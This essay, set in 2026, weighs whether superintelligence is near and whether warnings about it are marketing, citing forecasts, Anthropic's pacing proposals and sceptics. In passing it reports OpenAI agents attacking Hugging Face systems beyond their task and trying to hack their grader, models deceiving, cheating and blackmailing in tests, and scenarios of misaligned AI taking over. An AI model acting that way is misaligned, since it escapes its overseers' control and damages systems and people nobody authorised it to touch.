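# Is AI superintelligence imminent, and are warnings about it marketing?

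## What is claimed, and the warnings of September 2026

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It does not exist yet, but some of the people who build AI say that it may within years, and that it could then kill everyone. Critics say that today's systems lack abilities superintelligence would need, and that talk of doom helps AI companies sell their products and influence their own regulation. Specialists had argued about this for decades before a resignation in September 2026 set off a public dispute.

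### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, aged 27, left Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread of seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also wrote that those who build AI sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Mark, 2026, *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns, warning the company is racing toward superintelligence*). He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

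He complained, by Stanciuc's account, that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake. In this account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making such a decision alone. paddo (2026) reports in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September.

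The thread carried more weight because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger posted, adding that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

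Coxon gave the end of the decade as his deadline, with no probability attached, while Hubinger gave a probability over ten years, to 2036. Retellings soon blurred this difference. A post by paddo, for example, says Hubinger put extinction at over 10% "this decade", a much more alarming claim than the one he made. The same post quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying of Coxon, who had just quit, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

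### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei gave a longer answer on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing AI development. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which stated that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

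Two developments had persuaded Amodei that an option was no longer enough. The first was the speed of progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal. But he feared that in six to twelve months (between March and September 2027) a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A swarm would not have to be superintelligent to do this.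 Amodei offered the scenario as a worry, not a firm forecast.

The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable models, gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
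2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

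Pacing in this sense would let training continue, but companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

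Some of Amodei's competitors quickly supported him. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman also wanted companies to begin coordinating before any legislation. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also responded favourably, which the political writer Dave Karpf noted with some suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). In November, Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline adds legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but Amodei still calls a stop or a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

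### The White House lunch

President Donald Trump told the United Nations in late September that "we have to be careful" but that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026). Amodei dined privately with him on 27 September. Two days later Trump hosted a lunch for more than two dozen technology leaders, where Amodei raised concerns about safety, according to one executive who attended. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that Trump still opposed new safety rules after the lunch and told reporters of a shared belief in "tremendous self-regulation".

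The lunch did produce a document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

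- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and that keep it from breaking into systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
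- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that repairs happen.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding, and its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies already followed several of its recommendations. The accord resembles a weaker version of the first of Amodei's three steps, because it does not require external auditors to have the same access as employees. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, although such a limit was the main demand of Amodei's essay. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the work finished,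 according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What the words mean

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under this usage, superintelligence arrived years ago, because the new name covers everything that agencies used to call AI, including programs that do one narrow thing.

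Amodei's usage gives another date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he pictured a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. He thought this might be only one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning about "super-human intelligence". Yet a machine at the level of a Nobel laureate roughly matches the best humans, while superintelligence in the strict sense would far exceed them. A million such machines might or might not achieve what no group of people could, so the country of geniuses could arrive on Amodei's schedule without being superintelligence in the strict sense.

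*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft is a model treaty on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The definition suits a treaty, because it describes what the parties want to prevent. It is poorly suited to predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because no one could safely test whether an AI meets it. It also makes the power to destroy humanity part of what superintelligence means, but leaves open whether a superintelligence would use that power.

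Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks, and so comes before superintelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that never ends. Coxon and Hubinger were speaking specifically of extinction.

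The third term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic has used the term in a stricter and a broader sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Amodei's September essay uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and says "it is starting to happen". Both statements can be true, but a reader who applies the stricter definition to Amodei's statement will think Anthropic announced far more than it did.

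### Earlier warnings

The idea of superintelligence predates today's AI companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that condition in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue goals incompatible with human survival. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.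 That May, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

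### Four questions

Much of the quarrel comes from people answering one question with evidence that bears on another. There are four:

1. Is superintelligence near, that is, within about ten years?
2. Would it be dangerous?
3. Do the people who issue the warnings believe them?
4. What do the warnings bring about, in money, customers, laws or caution?

The first two questions are about machines, and a person can answer yes to either and no to the other. Superintelligence might be a century away and deadly when it comes, or close and harmless. The third question is about what people think and intend. The fourth is about consequences, which can happen whether or not anyone intended them.

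Calling the warnings marketing can therefore mean that the speakers do not believe what they say, which answers the third question, or that the warnings help to sell AI, which answers the fourth. Coxon's statement "This is not a marketing stunt" denies the first claim but does not address the second. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine, and also that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared.

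A warning can be sincere and still be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. Nine months later it released the whole model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some observers had suspected a publicity exercise from the start. The staff probably meant what they said, but they were wrong about that model. Reece (2026) writes in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that it now "seems quaint, not dangerous". Several of those staff, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

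Reece also suspects that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. That may well be so, but we can learn little from that about whether the danger is real. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont was then the world's largest maker of CFCs and was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the gases were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

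## The case that superintelligence could arrive within a few years

People who expect superintelligence soon argue mostly from trends. The computing power used to train AI has grown quickly for well over a decade, companies use it more efficiently every year, and the models keep improving. Those models now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. If this leads to recursive self-improvement, AI could surpass the best humans within a few years and keep improving. AI's contribution to its own progress has only recently begun to show in the data, and most of the disagreement is about how large it will become.

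### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei's forecasts concern what he calls "powerful AI", which he also describes as a "country of geniuses". As *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it, a single model would outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It could do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and could spend days or weeks on a task without help. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Each copy would work perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

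Amodei expects powerful AI soon because of how fast AI has improved. Three years before his January 2026 essay, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic. By the time he wrote it, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. He argues that if progress continues at that rate, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" of it in the next few. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the same trend would probably be enough to produce it.

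A company that had powerful AI, which Amodei compares to a country of geniuses, would presumably use much of it to build better AI. Anyone who accepts his dates therefore has some reason to expect superintelligence not long afterwards, even if powerful AI is not itself superintelligent.

### More computing power, better used

These forecasts rest on a regularity that researchers call "scaling laws". In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders found that a language model makes smaller errors in predicting text as its developers make it larger and train it with more data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the error by about the same proportion. Steady progress therefore requires inputs that keep multiplying, and its pace depends heavily on how fast they multiply.

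Computing power is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A tenfold increase takes about 30 months at the current rate, compared with 15 months at the 2023 rate. The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026). This growth matters if agents are to do AI research, though Epoch expects it to slow too.

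Better methods add to the gains from more chips. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, although their data fitted anything from 5 to 14 months. Forecasters multiply these gains by the growth in computing power to get the growth in "effective compute". If the computing power a company used for training grew in line with chip sales and its methods improved at Ho's rate, its effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year, or tenfold in 14 months.

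This growth can't continue indefinitely, because someone has to pay for the chips and find electricity for them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and research staff to slow. But Amodei's argument requires the trend to last only another year or two. People who expect a longer timeline can point to AI itself as a second source of progress.

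### AI that does AI research

Building a frontier model takes both engineering and research, and AI has taken on more of the engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company suspected was also too high.

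People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea. Anthropic concedes that today's methods may never produce an AI with that judgement, but doubts that the lack of it would stop the acceleration. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. Claude has also been getting better at choosing the next step in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI takes the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously too. In December 2025 it described this as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

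The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, conducting about fifteen interviews with employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Eight times the code and perhaps four times the output per researcher came with only about twice the rate of progress, which suggests that something other than labour also limits research.

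METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and the multiple drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would explain the drop and mean that part of the acceleration isn't real. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

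Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. I think the acceleration is likely, but its size is poorly known.

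Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In its S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues from METR's figures that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI gets better at it.

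### A simple model of self-improvement

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. Let S be the quality of the software, measured so that doubling S doubles the research the AIs can do in a month. Let E be all the research effort to date. The model has two rules:

- S grows as E^r, where the exponent r measures how well research pays off.
- The research effort per month grows in proportion to S.

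Each time S doubles, the total effort required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AIs now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 6 months and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. The second takes 5.3 months, the third 4.8 and the seventh 3, and the total never exceeds about 55 months, however many doublings there are. In the model, the software becomes infinitely good at that point. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what software can get out of any set of chips. But the model gives a 4,096-fold improvement after 41 months. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The first three take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress keeps slowing but never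 stops.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to a 64-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 140 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 7 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 27.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 14.5 months |

The published estimates cover this whole range. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Estimating r is hard because nobody has a good measure of research effort or software quality. Computing power has also grown along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that credits all the progress to the researchers will be too high.

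The model's simplifications could make it overstate or understate progress. Today's AI does only part of the research, so the feedback is weaker than the model assumes. But companies keep buying chips, so progress could stay fast for some time even if r is below 1.

### How the "AI 2027" forecasters reason

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned this sort of reasoning into a detailed story, in which AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and most of his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were later. They now forecast several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

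- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

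In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast the first milestone by extrapolating "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

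These inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the uplift is 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4. The fuller model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also accounts for automation speeding up later progress and for "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) described a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. Around then, the group estimated that real progress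 was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

METR's assessment then shifted the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They infer from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

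The forecasters projected this forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending what employees report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they rely on the same company's data. The full model also made METR's estimate look very unlikely, which could mean that the model underestimates the pace of progress, or that METR's uncertain estimate is too high. The forecasters looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

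Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks they have moved in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date a lot.

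### What could slow it down

An AI company with a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on. This may be the most serious objection, because it challenges the model's second rule, that research effort grows in proportion to S. Suppose chips are so scarce that doubling S raises effective research effort by only 41%, a factor of the square root of 2. Even with r at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

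People who expect superintelligence soon reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, and that more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers have about four times as much research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, as the median researcher, so AI could gain a lot by choosing better. Both would help, but neither can remove the need for experiments. The forecasters lowered their odds of a very fast takeoff in August, after they accounted for the time it takes to train a new model with each batch of improvements.

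Economists make the related point that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The model already allows for this, since a lower r means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Chips kept improving for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers, and AI could expand its own workforce much faster. Whether that would be fast enough depends on whether r exceeds 1.

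Returns could also fall suddenly. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten, but says it has not seen them bend yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. These observations give only limited support to the case for superintelligence within a few years, because an S-curve gives little warning before it flattens.

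The remaining objection is that the slowest step sets the pace, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. At Anthropic, Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it. The company then had Claude review code too, and people who expect superintelligence soon think AI will clear each new bottleneck the same way. That may be true of work done on computers, but some steps may be hard to speed up. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 25% chance that unforeseen bottlenecks would stretch the path from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months.

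Delays are longer outside the laboratory. As Anthropic notes, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. These delays are a good reason to expect superintelligence to change daily life more slowly than it improves itself, but a weaker reason to think it is far off.

### From very capable to dangerous

To illustrate the danger, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million AI geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. They might instead faithfully follow the orders of a terrorist or a dictator.

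Some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that AI systems would almost certainly choose to seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal and developers do not know how to give an AI exactly the goals they want. Amodei thinks this argument relies too heavily on a tidy theory, and he denies that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles. He argues more modestly that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems already deceive, cheat and blackmail in tests. As models become more capable and pursue goals more consistently, some of this strange behaviour could become persistent and destructive.

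Recursive self-improvement leaves less time to find such faults. Lifland and his co-authors think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one would then design its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

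## The case that the warnings assume abilities AI does not have

Many sceptics answer the warnings by pointing to something that AI lacks. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. AI could kill everyone only if it had a certain ability.
2. Today's AI does not have that ability.
3. AI will not gain it in the period that the warnings cover, which ends around 2030 for Coxon and in 2036 for Hubinger.
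4. So AI will not kill everyone in that period.

Sceptics often leave out the third premise. Without it, they have shown only that today's AI won't kill everyone, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger claimed that it would. Sceptics also disagree about which ability AI lacks. Some say goals, some say general intelligence, and others say the power to change the world without waiting for companies, courts and governments to cooperate. Still others object simply that superintelligence does not exist. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

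### Whether a language model has goals

Richard Seymour sets out the conceptual objection in full in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A large language model, he argues, is a fixed function that runs whenever someone uses it. It has no inner life and does nothing between uses, so it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may still find it useful to predict what a model will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". Seymour grants that this predicts well in the conditions researchers have tested. But he thinks a "goal" in this sense is only a name for a regularity in the model's output, so it can't cause anything. Bostrom's account of the danger requires goals that are causes, because in it one unintended goal leads to others, such as avoiding shutdown and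 gathering resources.

The linguist Emily Bender has a related objection about meaning. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. From the patterns in their messages, it learns to predict replies well enough to pass for one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take a similar view of chatbots in *The AI Con* (2025), calling them "synthetic text extruding machines". Philip Ball, who quotes Bender in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that critics should challenge this framing instead of disputing probabilities, because anyone who argues that the risk is 1% and not 10% has already accepted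 that the question makes sense.

The usual reply is that an AI needs only to steer reliably towards an outcome to be dangerous. A chess program has no desires, but a beginner who plays a strong one can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. One goal can also lead to others. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, protects its queen because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. Nobody gave it that aim, and it does not need an inner life to have it. Even the thermostat's setting is a cause, since turning it up brings the heating on. Seymour may well be right that we learn nothing about what it is like to be a language model, if it is like anything, by talking about its goals, but an AI could be dangerous whether or not it has experiences.

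Both sides cite the attack on Hugging Face. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that OpenAI switched off the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploits. By his account, the model reasoned that Hugging Face's collection of security programs might help, and broke in. It then finished the task and reported its results, without going on to pursue aims of its own. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI did a horrible job of designing its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems meant to contain them.

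A machine can do exactly what it was asked to do and still be dangerous. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a machine to make paperclips, and it converts the whole planet into them. The worry has always been partly about machines that carry out instructions by means nobody foresaw, and by Kaplan's own account the model chose a target that its task did not require. Kaplan would call this a bug, which is fair, but an extremely capable system with such a bug could do great harm.

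The incident does not show a goal that outlasted its task. Seymour's remark about persistence is useful here because people can test it. A model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, but the software around an agent saves notes and files, so the whole system can pursue one task for days. It is harder to establish whether models carry an aim from one task to the next against their instructions.

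The conceptual objection does not imply anything about when superintelligence will arrive or how it will behave. Someone could accept all of Seymour's argument and still expect a superintelligence with no inner life in 2028. LeCun and Kaplan, however, expect misbehaviour to keep resulting from bad instructions and poor containment, which competent engineers can fix. Kaplan thinks that even a superintelligent AI would only wait for input. People who fear near-term superintelligence expect some highly capable models to resist correction, or to pursue aims that nobody gave them, even when the engineers have done their job well.

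### Whether current methods lack something essential

LeCun's main objection is technical. To plan, a system needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action, so that the system can compare actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Language models learn mostly from text, and LeCun thinks a world model will have to learn from video, sound and other noisy data. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he considers them essentially useless with real sensor data and says this is why we still lack household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

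In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI only replays what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no single system could suddenly appear and take over.

One of LeCun's older arguments helps explain the exception. In talks in 2023, he assumed that each word a model produces has some small chance e of making the answer wrong. The chance that an answer of n words is correct is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 words is correct only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that language models were doomed. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and agents now check their work, fix errors and work for days. They do this best where something outside the model can catch the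 errors, such as a program's tests or a proof checker like Lean.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, bases much of his current case on this argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will generalise. Alpöge guided the work for months. The 250,000-page proof relied on the proof-checking software Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of computer-checkable mathematics, which hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. Marcus compares the result to the computer Deep Blue beating the world chess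 champion in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

The objection that humans guided the AI is weaker for the mathematical results that OpenAI released in bulk on 6 October and attributed to an unreleased model. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method or failure rate. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI or a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answer.

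Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, goes further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published the day after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many key innovations away, and scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. But developers didn't work out in advance how to give models most of their current abilities. They trained larger models on more data and then found out what the models could do. The next ability may not appear the same way, but not knowing how to build something is weaker evidence against it in AI than in bridge-building.

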